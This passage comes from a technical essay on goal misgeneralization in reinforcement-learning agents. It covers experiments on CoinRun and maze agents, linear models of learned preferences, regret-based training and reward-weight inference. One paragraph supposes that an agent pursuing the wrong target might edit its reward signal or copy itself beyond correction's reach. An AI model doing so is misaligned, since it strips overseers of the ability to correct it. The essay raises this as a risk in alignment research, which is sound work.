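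### When the critic and the actor disagree

The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated the value of the current state, with some layers shared between them. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. In a successor-feature agent, one vector w determines both the values and the actions. Langosco and colleagues checked whether the CoinRun agents' actor and critic had the same target.

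One test of the critic compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This fits the weights (0, 0.5). But a value is the product of predictions and weights, so the critic might instead have been predicting a coin beside every end wall.

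To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same target should have stopped there or turned back. But the agent kept going right and passed through the wall every time it got there (n = 114). They call the actor's target a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

No single w accounts for both outputs, because an agent that maximizes ψ·w with accurate predictions would stay where the value was highest. "Moved right" is also a poor candidate for a feature with an undetermined weight. Training included many steps to the right that brought no reward, so a regression on "reached the coin" and "moved right" would give "moved right" a weight of zero. The actor may simply have learned a habit of moving right, since that was nearly always correct during training.

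Neither output was trained on the space beyond the wall, so the experiment doesn't show that they would also disagree in more familiar places. But it does show that these agents can have a competent policy whose direction comes from neither the true reward nor the values used to train it, a possibility the two-part model omits.

### Looking for the target inside the network

If a network stored its goal separately from its skills, researchers should be able to find the goal and change it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

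The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. Three distances were enough to predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent was less likely to go for distant cheese.

Distance also affects the choice in the corridor model, but through discounting. Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999, at which twenty extra steps reduce a reward's value by only 2%. With fixed weights and accurate predictions, distance should hardly matter unless the cheese and the corner are worth almost the same. Straight-line distance shouldn't matter at all once the number of steps is known. Mini and colleagues tentatively suspect that it does, but leaving out the straight-line distance from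 the fork lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. The network may detect or predict nearby cheese better, which would affect ψ. Or, as Mini and colleagues believe, its preferences may depend on the situation, which a fixed w would not describe.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the position of the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity recorded in another maze changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes if the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it had been in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

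Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a place the researchers chose. But places far from the route to the top right were harder to target, and moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

In the successor-feature model, the edit changes where the cheese appears to be, not how much it is worth. It therefore alters the input to the agent's predictions and leaves w unchanged, although it looks at first like an edit to the goal.

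Another experiment comes closer to altering a weight. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and the agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right-hand corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it made no difference. Raising a weight should make a target more attractive and lowering it should make the target less attractive, unless the preference is already at its limit, so these vectors are poor candidates for components of w.

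Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained maze agents with a type of layer whose weights are easier to analyse. They used linear classifiers to detect whether there was cheese at one chosen position, based on 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. The classifiers were almost perfect on the outputs of the network's main blocks, so this network also represents where the cheese is. Their agent trained in the ordinary maze game, with cheese as the only target, so the experiment didn't test how a network weighs one target against another.

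Neither study isolates a set of weights that could be corrected while the skills stay the same. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary system with such weights. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices, scoring each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. The customer's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), but (1, −5, 2) explains her past choices equally well, because she always chose a direct flight and both sets of weights penalize stops heavily. With the second set, the assistant looks for expensive night flights and books the worst option available. Shah and colleagues assume that its designers can fix it by changing the three weights directly. No one has yet managed to correct the maze or CoinRun agents this way.

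## Do learned goals behave like a weighted sum of features?

Even without finding reward weights inside a network, researchers can check whether an agent's choices are consistent with such weights. If an agent has learned the reward φ·ŵ, its preference for a red cross should follow from its preferences for red things and for crosses. Brown and Young ran what seems to be the closest test of this idea.

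### Choosing between two objects

The mazes had 8×8 cells, and the agents saw them as colour images. An agent gained one point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points on every other step. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 200 steps. There were 12 possible goal objects, each a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. The maze changed in every episode, but the goal stayed the same throughout each three-million-step stage of training.

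Twelve of the 298 agents trained on one goal each. Copies of these twelve then trained in a second stage, each on one of eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. Training for the other 190 also included distractors, objects that had no effect on the reward.

Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. The training rewards didn't determine how an agent should choose between, for example, a blue cross and a red ring, so the choices could easily have been erratic.

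To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is then

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

No set of scores can make this formula fit an agent that usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even over objects they had never seen. But the fit allowed each object to have any score, so this result doesn't show that the score of a red cross is related to the score of a red ring.

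### What the agents learned to value

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature gives a rough value for that feature. Shape generally counted for more than colour. Crosses counted most and black, the colour of the maze walls, counted least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

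An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training therefore mattered for goals with a shared feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order for goals with nothing in common.

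### Ten weights and a saliency matrix

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate each agent's training with only ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. They call the method latent policy gradients. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ·Sw,

where w holds the ten latent weights and S is a "saliency matrix", which controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. The entries of S off the diagonal let training on one feature change the value of another. The value v plays the part of the score, and doing nothing has a value of zero.

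The simulation starts with all latent weights equal and adjusts w by gradient ascent to make the agent more likely to reach its training goal. This alone would make the goal's value grow forever, so Brown and Young add a bonus for randomness with strength τ. The gradient then reaches zero when the goal's value is 1/τ. For a second goal, the simulation continues from the weights learned in the first stage.

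S has 55 free entries, which together with τ and the starting value make 57 fitted hyperparameters. All 298 agents share these values, so the simulated agents differ only in their training histories.

If training starts from zero and has no distractors, each gradient step changes w by a multiple of Sᵀφ_g, where φ_g describes the goal. After training on that goal, the value of another object φ′ is

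(1/τ) × φ′·SSᵀφ_g / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖².

This is Brown and Young's equation (6), and it contains the coin example as a special case. Let the two features record only whether the coin and the end are present, so that φ_g = (1, 1), and set S = diag(1, 2) and τ = 1. Then Sᵀφ_g = (1, 2), whose squared length is 5, and SSᵀ = diag(1, 4). The coin alone is worth

(1, 0)·(1, 4)/5 = 0.2,

and the end alone is worth

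(0, 1)·(1, 4)/5 = 0.8.

The latent weights are (0.2, 0.4), the same as in the coin example. The factor of 2 that was the size of the wall feature is now part of S, and both calculations give the minimum-change fit.

For real networks, Brown and Young estimate S from the agents' behaviour. Their fitted SSᵀ has diagonal entries of 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Putting the whole fitted matrix into equation (6) gives the following division of a goal's value between its two features:

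| Training goal | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |
| Black diamond | 36% | 64% |

The first two rows reproduce the difference between the red-cross and red-diamond agents. They don't count as a prediction, because the fit included those agents. The table also shows that "shape beats colour" holds only on average, since red outweighs the diamond.

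### Training as repeated projection

All the weights that give a goal a value of exactly 1/τ lie on a flat surface, called a hyperplane. Training moves w straight towards this surface and stops there, so each stage projects the weights onto the surface for its own goal. (Brown and Young run only 100 gradient steps per stage, so the simulated weights get close to the surface but needn't reach it.)

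A small calculation shows how projection produces persistence and inhibition. Suppose the features are red, diamond and cross, S is the identity matrix, τ is 1, and the weights start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage has to add only 0.5, which it splits between red and cross:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
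|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The diamond keeps its value in the third row because the second stage never updates it. Red gains value, and the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage. Swapping the two stages swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, it would have shared no features with the red cross, and the order would have made no difference.

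The learning curves are also consistent with goals behaving like a weighted sum of features. An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed, but for some pairs of goals it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing.

Brown and Young point out that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which also predicts that old learning can block new learning. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later paired with the light, because the light already predicts the food.

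The Kaczmarz method, long used to solve systems of linear equations, relies on the same kind of projection. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) connects it to models that learn a sequence of linear regression tasks. When each task imposes a single linear condition on the weights, as a goal does here, one Kaczmarz step fits the current task perfectly (*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, 2025).

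But fitting the current task can worsen the fit on an earlier one. In the third row of the table, the red diamond is worth 1.25 instead of 1. If the two stages alternated forever, the weights would settle at 2/3 for red and 1/3 each for diamond and cross, which fit both goals. Evron and colleagues prove that when a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle, the errors on earlier tasks shrink at a guaranteed rate, but the weights can converge arbitrarily slowly. So an agent might do well on all its old tasks while its weights are still far from their final values. Brown and Young's agents had at most two stages, so the experiment doesn't test this.

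### How well the linear model fits

Brown and Young measure the distance between the predicted and observed proportions of the three outcomes (the first object, the second object or neither) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The last column of the table below is for models fitted only to agents with one stage of training and tested on agents with two:

| Model | All agents | Held-out training histories | From one stage to two |
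|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds pairs of features, diagonal S | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| Diagonal S | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model does almost as well on training histories it hasn't seen as on those it was fitted to, which is good evidence that the 57 numbers describe something general about these agents. The model that uses only the last stage does poorly, which confirms that earlier goals have a lasting effect.

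The most direct evidence on linearity comes from two more models that Brown and Young fit to each agent's observed choices, without simulating its training. The divergence falls to 0.092 when each of the 24 objects has its own free score, and rises to 0.125 when each agent has only ten values, one for each feature. The ten values therefore achieve about 88% of the improvement over equal chances that the 24 scores achieve. A weighted sum of features is a good but incomplete approximation for these agents.

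The missing part may include combinations of features. A model with pairs of features can value a red cross for being a red cross, as well as for its redness and its shape. Adding pairs to the linear model with a diagonal S improved the fit in every test. The model with pairs did worse than the proposed model, but that comparison is less fair because Brown and Young restricted the model with pairs to a diagonal S to limit the number of parameters, so it couldn't represent how training on one feature affects the value of another.

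The model does almost as well when it ignores the order of the stages, so the projection account of order has weak support. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet capture them properly. The design also limited how much order could matter. Of the 108 agents trained without distractors, 12 had one stage, 8 had the same goal twice, and 48 had two goals with no feature in common. If S is diagonal and convergence is complete, order could change the final weights of only the other 40. Ignoring order makes a larger difference in the last column, which includes only agents with two stages.

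A linear model is more likely to fit these objects because Brown and Young built them by combining every colour with every shape. Goals in other settings may have no such parts, or their parts may matter only in combination. For instance, an agent that must bring a key to a matching door would need to value the match, not the key's colour plus the door's colour. All the agents also used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and learned by the same algorithm in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history.

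### From scores back to rewards

The linear score in Brown and Young's model is not necessarily a linear reward. The model chooses between objects at random, with better odds for those with higher scores, whereas a successor-feature agent always goes to the object with the higher discounted value. The agent's choices still vary between mazes because the distances to the objects vary.

Suppose such an agent expects V points for reaching an object n steps away and expects the episode to end there. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Brown and Young used, and a loss of 0.1 on every earlier step, its expected return is

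0.95^(n−1) × (V + 2) − 2.

The agent therefore prefers object A to object B if

ln(V_A + 2) − ln(V_B + 2) > (n_A − n_B) × ln(1/0.95).

Over many mazes with randomly placed objects, A wins more often when the left-hand side is larger, so ln(V + 2) acts as a score. For V = 0, 0.5 and 1, it equals 0.69, 0.92 and 1.10, and these values lie close to a straight line. In these mazes, an agent with a linear reward would therefore have nearly linear scores, as Brown and Young found.

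This depends on the penalty for each step. Without the penalty, the score would be ln V, which falls from 0 to −0.69 as V falls from 1 to 0.5 and then drops without limit as V approaches zero. Repeating the experiment in a game without a step penalty should therefore produce scores that are far from linear, even if the reward is linear.

### Why did shape beat colour here?

In the earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Brown and Young attribute their own result to a known tendency of convolutional networks to rely on shape. But both experiments used convolutional networks and produced opposite results, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation.

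The experiments differed in how clearly the agents could see the shapes. Brown and Young drew each cell with 16×16 pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that in the largest of the earlier mazes, a visible line or gem shrank to between one and four coloured pixels, too few to show much of a shape. But the preference for the gem persisted in their smaller maze, where the shapes were clear, so visibility doesn't explain everything either.

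The colour channels account for much of the agents' preference for the gem, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek report one result they say they can't explain. They trained another 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel against a black background. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers had expected no misgeneralization in this setting.

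The evidence that Brown and Young cite for a shape preference is also weaker than it looks. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Shown a new object, a classifier matched it by shape instead of colour 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. But Ritter and colleagues attribute the preference partly to the photographs and their labels, and Brown and Young's agents started from random weights and never saw those photographs.

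In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three types of network, one of them convolutional, on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. When the cues later disagreed, all three types relied mostly on colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to rely on cues with a short description, and that colour is the simplest.

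The conflict is easier to understand if which feature dominates depends on the particular images. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They showed a convolutional network images of a circle and a square, each of which indicated the label by its colour. The network relied too heavily on whichever object covered more pixels, even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly finds that networks first learn the features that account for most of the variation in the raw images, often colours or backgrounds.

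These results support the role of feature size in the coin example, but Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased and that adding a single nonlinear layer produced the bias. Unlike the coin and the end, the two features in their images sometimes predicted different labels, which gives a linear model enough information to weight them correctly. A nonlinear network can therefore favor the easier feature even when its training data could have corrected it, which regression on fixed features doesn't predict.

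A test that puts two cues in conflict shows which one wins, while a test that removes one cue shows how much the network needed it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the two tests can give different results without contradicting each other. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) used the second kind of test and found that networks for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, while those for remote sensing were highly sensitive to texture. It concludes that the architecture doesn't determine which cue a network relies on. Brown and Young offered their agents competing objects, so their results show which features win but not how much the agents use the others.

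An agent's preferences also depend partly on chance. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and their preference for shape varied considerably even though their accuracy was nearly identical. Brown and Young used one seed per training history, so they can't tell how much of a single agent's preference was due to chance. They argue that training on many similar histories serves a similar purpose to running several seeds, which is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents but not for individual cases such as the red-diamond agent.

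So the fitted saliency matrix describes how these networks learned from these images. A designer with different objects or a different network would have to measure it again.

### Do the agents hold successor features?

The experiment doesn't test this, because Brown and Young's model has no counterpart to ψ and doesn't represent the maze or the route. A successor-feature agent could produce these choices, but so could a network that has only learned to steer towards anything that looks enough like its old goal.

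In some episodes, an agent reached neither object. A successor-feature agent that expected any object to end the episode would rarely wander for 200 steps, because every step reduces its reward by 0.1 and reaching even a worthless object would stop these penalties. Yet Brown and Young report that their agents typically didn't pursue most objects. Perhaps the agents expected that an unfamiliar object wouldn't end the episode, failed to recognize it as an object, or got lost on the way. In the model, all of these appear as a low value for the object, so a change in the model's weights can fit behavior that came from an error in the agent's predictions.

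## What would correct the weights, and how should an agent act until then?

A few reward labels from distinguishing levels are enough to determine the weights, but an agent may take a long time to learn from them. Suppose that, of the labelled transitions that reach an object, 98% still reach the coin and the end together (reward 1), 1% reach the coin alone (reward 1), and 1% reach the end alone (reward 0). With b = 2, the matrix E[φφᵀ], averaged over these transitions, has rows (0.99, 1.96) and (1.96, 3.96). Its determinant is 0.0788, so it is invertible, and exact least squares returns the true weights, (1, 0).

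### How fast do rare labels work?

Gradient descent reaches the same answer, but slowly. The eigenvalues of the matrix are about 4.93 and 0.016, so for small steps the error shrinks about 309 times more slowly in one direction than in the other. The slow direction is almost exactly (2, −1), the direction that was previously undetermined. With a step size of 0.01, the error halves in about 14 steps along the fast direction and about 4,340 along the slow one. An agent that starts from (0.2, 0.4) needs about 1,500 object-reaching transitions before it chooses the coin at the junction, and only about 30 of these show one target without the other.

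Seeing the end alone corrects the weights as fast as seeing the coin alone. The correction along a direction is proportional to the squared component of φ in that direction, which for the undetermined direction is b²/(1 + b²) in both events. With b = 2, this is 0.8. Since 2% of transitions separate the targets, the small eigenvalue is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. Designers who can't easily place a coin elsewhere can therefore show the agent end walls without a coin.

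A penalty on large weights can keep the evidence from changing what the agent does. If the designers add 0.1 times the squared length of w to the average squared error, the fitted weights are 0.30 for the coin and 0.67 for the end. At the junction, going left is then worth 0.200 and going right 0.260, so the agent still walks to the end. The penalty's coefficient of 0.1 is more than six times the small eigenvalue. Rupf and colleagues add their penalty to the total error instead of the average, so it matters less as labels accumulate. With a penalty of 1 on that scale, a thousand object-reaching transitions would bring the coin's weight to 0.95 and the end's to 0.05.

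By contrast, a single wrong prediction can reverse the agent's choice if the agent changes its weights to remove the error completely. At the end without the coin, the agent predicts a reward of 0.8 and gets nothing. The smallest change that removes this error moves the weights from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.2, 0), which makes the agent prefer the coin.

The agent's weights are still wrong, because they predict a reward of only 0.2 for the coin and the end together. If the agent has kept its earlier labels, it can fit them all at once, and the only solution is a weight of 1 for the coin and 0 for the end. If it has kept only its latest weights, the next ordinary level moves them to 0.36 for the coin and 0.32 for the end. Going left at the junction is then worth 0.236 and going right 0.248, so the agent makes the same mistake again. After a second wasted trip and another ordinary level, the weights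 are 0.488 for the coin and 0.512 for the end, and the agent takes the coin from then on.

### Does the mistake correct itself?

One reply to worries about goal misgeneralization is that it usually corrects itself in an agent that keeps learning. The agent pursues the wrong target in a new situation, gets less reward than it expected and updates its values. The corridor example supports this, since two wasted trips were enough to correct even an agent that forgets its earlier labels. With gradient steps of 0.1 and plenty of ordinary levels between trips, three would be enough.

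The argument assumes that the agent keeps receiving rewards and updates its weights in response. The coin and maze agents had finished training when the researchers tested them, so wasted trips could not change their weights. Seeing the reward isn't enough either. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with coloured spheres, the agent could observe its losses but kept following the wrong partner.

Some mistakes also do damage before they can be corrected. An agent whose weight on lava is zero will learn the true weight of −5 from one crossing, if it fits that transition exactly. This does little harm in a video game, where the next episode starts afresh, but a robot that melts can't use the corrected weight.

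An agent can also stop visiting the places where it would learn that it is wrong. The agent whose earlier task rewarded touching the wall ended up with weights of (−0.2, 0.6) for the coin and the end. Fitting one unrewarded visit to the end exactly changes its weights to (−0.2, 0). It now expects −0.2 from the coin, with or without the end, so it prefers to reach neither. Unless something makes it explore, it will never collect another coin or discover its mistake. If it had kept its old labels, the same visit would have given it the true weights.

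These exceptions matter more for agents that can influence their own training. An agent that pursues the wrong target might edit its reward signal or copy itself somewhere the signal doesn't reach, and a later correction could not undo that. Continued learning also can't identify the intended target without rewards that distinguish it from the alternatives. If the people who assign rewards can't tell whether an outcome is good, the agent may act in that situation for years without receiving such a reward.

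### Searching for the levels that expose the mistake

Designers could look for the informative levels before deployment by using regret, the difference between the best return available on a level and the return the agent gets there. The agent with weights (0.2, 0.4) has zero regret on a training level but a regret of 0.656 at the junction. If junctions make up 1% of the levels, they add less than 0.007 to the average loss, which the designers could easily overlook. A program that picked levels by their regret would repeatedly send the agent to the junction.

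Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this idea in their maze tasks. The objective is minimax regret: for each policy, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels with the highest regret, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is smallest. They prove that any policy within ε of the best possible worst case loses at most ε on any mixture of levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. The reason is simple. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally on all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that can't lose more than ε anywhere. (If the agent can't see the whole level, the bound has an additional term for the regret that no single policy could avoid.)

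The theorem assumes a perfect adversary, and the bound worsens in proportion to the adversary's shortcomings. The experiments used two approximate adversaries. One samples levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer for the agent to train on. The other does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels in its buffer. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

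Both adversaries usually raised the proportion of distinguishing levels well above their share in the mixture. In the task with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, about a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The editing adversary was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, if the researchers gave it the exact regret, computed by a program that solved each maze. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could succeed only if its edits could create them.

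Regret is hard to measure without a program that solves the level. The practical estimate was the highest return the agent had ever obtained on a level minus its current average return there. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate was so poor that training with the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high return there by chance, and the estimate understated its regret.

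The same thing can happen in the corridor. If the agent has always gone straight to the end at the junction, its best and average returns there are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero. A clumsier agent would sometimes have reached the coin by accident, showing that a higher return was possible. The estimate therefore works worst for an agent that pursues the wrong target very reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best possible return. They also hope that more capable systems will make more capable adversaries, but this helps only if the adversary's estimate of the best possible return improves too.

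### Who supplies the reward on the new levels?

Minimax regret also requires a correct reward on the levels the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that reward functions may be wrong in precisely such unusual cases. Suppose the designers' reward program detected success by contact with the end wall. It would give correct rewards on every ordinary level, but at the junction it would give 1 for the end and 0 for the coin. The only weights that fit all the labels would then be (0, 0.5). Measured by this reward, the agent would have no regret at the junction, and the search for distinguishing levels would have made it certain of the wrong target.

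Someone therefore has to judge the new situations independently of the old reward program. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4, a large language model, as the judge. They trained a maze agent with the cheese in a top-right region, paused training after two thirds of the 75 million steps, and showed GPT-4 300 of the agent's paths. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training mazes didn't separate the cheese from its location.

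The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of paths. They asked about each pair in both orders because GPT-4 slightly favored whichever path came second. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to finish training the agent on the *original* mazes. The agent's test reward rose for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4, but did not rise when the cheese was always in exactly the same corner.

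The successor-feature model explains the exception. GPT-4's judgements may have distinguished the cheese from the corner, but the agent went back to mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. In those mazes, a correct reward model and a wrong one can reward the same behaviour. A successor-feature agent could have fitted its weights directly to labels from the new mazes, without any more practice.

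### Better inference from the same rewards

Pretrained agents have a separate task vector, and several recent methods help them estimate it better. Most of these methods address scarce labels, noise, or rewards that the features can't fully express. These problems need different remedies from the coin problem, though they can look alike because all of them give the agent a bad vector.

The method with the best chance of separating correlated features is the optimistic task inference of Rupf and colleagues. Their agent starts without any labels and receives a reward at every step. It keeps an estimate ŵ and a matrix V, which is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the transitions so far. It then looks for the policy with the highest value of

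ψ·ŵ + β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

The square root measures how uncertain the policy's return is, and β sets how large a bonus the agent gives to that uncertainty. The agent then chooses the policy that could earn the highest return under some weights still compatible with the observed rewards.

In the coin example, suppose the agent has seen a thousand ordinary arrivals, and λ and β are both 1. At the junction, going left has an estimated value of 0.131 and an uncertainty of 0.587, for a total of 0.718. Going right has 0.310 and 0.347, for a total of 0.656. The agent goes left and finds the coin. With β below about 0.74, it would go right, get no reward, and learn that the end alone is worthless. Either trip supplies the missing equation, and because V and the running totals retain the old labels, the agent doesn't revert to its earlier estimate afterwards.

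Rupf and colleagues prove that the total regret over n episodes grows no faster than about d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes perfect successor features, a reward that is linear in the features apart from noise, and an agent that changes its task vector only between episodes. In tests on 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, the agent needed only five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match one whose task vector came from 50,000 labelled states. These tests measured how quickly the agent learns without a large labelled dataset. They weren't designed to test whether it can distinguish an intended target from a companion, so the result for the coin is a prediction from the mathematics.

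Optimism is also dangerous where mistakes are irreversible. If the lava is back on the right-hand route, three steps from the junction, and the agent has never seen lava, its uncertainty about going right rises to 0.881. This brings the total to 1.191, well above the 0.718 for going left. The agent crosses the lava because it doesn't know what lava is worth, and its true return is −4.05. The regret bound permits this because it limits the total loss over many episodes and assumes more will follow.

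*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Least squares treats all errors in the predicted reward alike, so when most states have low reward, they can dominate the fit and leave the few high-reward states badly predicted. The paper bounds the agent's loss by the product of the largest reward error and the difference between the states its policy visits and those the optimal policy visits. The loss is therefore zero when both policies visit the same states, even if the predicted rewards are wrong.

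The method starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to raise the predicted rewards of high-reward states and lower those of the rest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions. It needs no new experience and takes about a second. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks from OGBench, a collection of robot simulations, it increased the average success rate over five kinds of learned features from 28.7% to 35.1%. Two methods that practised each task for 20 episodes reached 20.8% and 27.7%. It also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. In a maze, increasing the number of features of one kind from 50 to 500 reduced the success rate of least squares from 74.3% to 9.2%, while the new method still achieved 79.6%.

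None of this corrects the agent's preference for the end over the coin. On the original training data, each adjustment moves w by a multiple of (1, 2), as gradient descent does, so an agent that starts from (0.2, 0.4) still values the end four times as much as the coin.

Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, change the features themselves. In many tasks, fewer than 1% of transitions carry a reward. A regression with dozens of features will then find some that match the few rewards by chance, and the weights on these features add noise to every prediction. During pretraining, the researchers penalize the sum of the absolute values in each state's feature vector while holding its length fixed, which favours vectors with only a few large entries. In tests on 65 tasks, this increased the average return on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, from 661 to 714, and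 the average success rate on OGBench from 38.0% to 48.4%. (The success rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the same unmodified model scored 32.6% in one and 38.0% in the other.)

Predicted rewards also tracked progress towards the goal more closely with the sparse features in most of the domains tested. This advantage stayed roughly constant as the number of labels rose from 10,000 upwards, so the method does more than compensate for a shortage of labels. But the coin and the wall are linked in every labelled level, unlike features that match by chance. Even if sparse features gave the coin and the wall a coordinate each, the labels would determine only the sum of their values.

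### Choosing among weights that fit

An agent that can't yet obtain a distinguishing label must still choose a direction at the junction. It could consider all the vectors that fit instead of acting on just one. If neither target has a negative value, the coin alone is worth x, between 0 and 1, and the end alone is worth 1 − x. Going left then returns 0.656x, and going right returns 0.387(1 − x).

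One cautious rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. If the agent goes left, it loses at most 0.387, which happens if only the end matters. If it goes right, it loses at most 0.656, which happens if only the coin matters. It therefore goes left and gets the coin. But the rule selects the coin only because the coin is nearer, and it would send the agent to the end if the two distances were swapped.

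Another cautious rule, often called max-min, is to maximize the lowest possible return. Both routes have a worst case of zero, so this rule can't choose between them unless the agent can randomize. The best mixture goes left with a probability of about 37% and right otherwise. Its expected return is 0.244 for every value of x, because the agent collects the two features in the same proportion as in training, and the labels determine what that combination is worth. This holds even if x can be negative or greater than 1.

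If x is between 0 and 1, randomizing also lowers the largest possible expected regret to 0.244, but the odds that achieve this are reversed, at 63% for the coin and 37% for the end. Two reasonable forms of caution therefore favour opposite targets on the same evidence. Either mixture would earn more on average than the skilled agent with the wrong weights, which earns nothing, but neither rule contains any information about what the designers wanted.

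Liu and colleagues apply max-min to much larger problems. They start from an imperfect reward and a reference policy, and assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the imperfect one over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent then maximizes its return under the worst reward consistent with this assumption. Let R be the imperfect reward, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, and let E[R] be its average under the new policy. They prove that the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, with the true reward rescaled in the same way, is at least

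r·E[R] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[R]²),

where χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from those of the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the more the agent has to gain from a new behaviour before the guarantee favours it.

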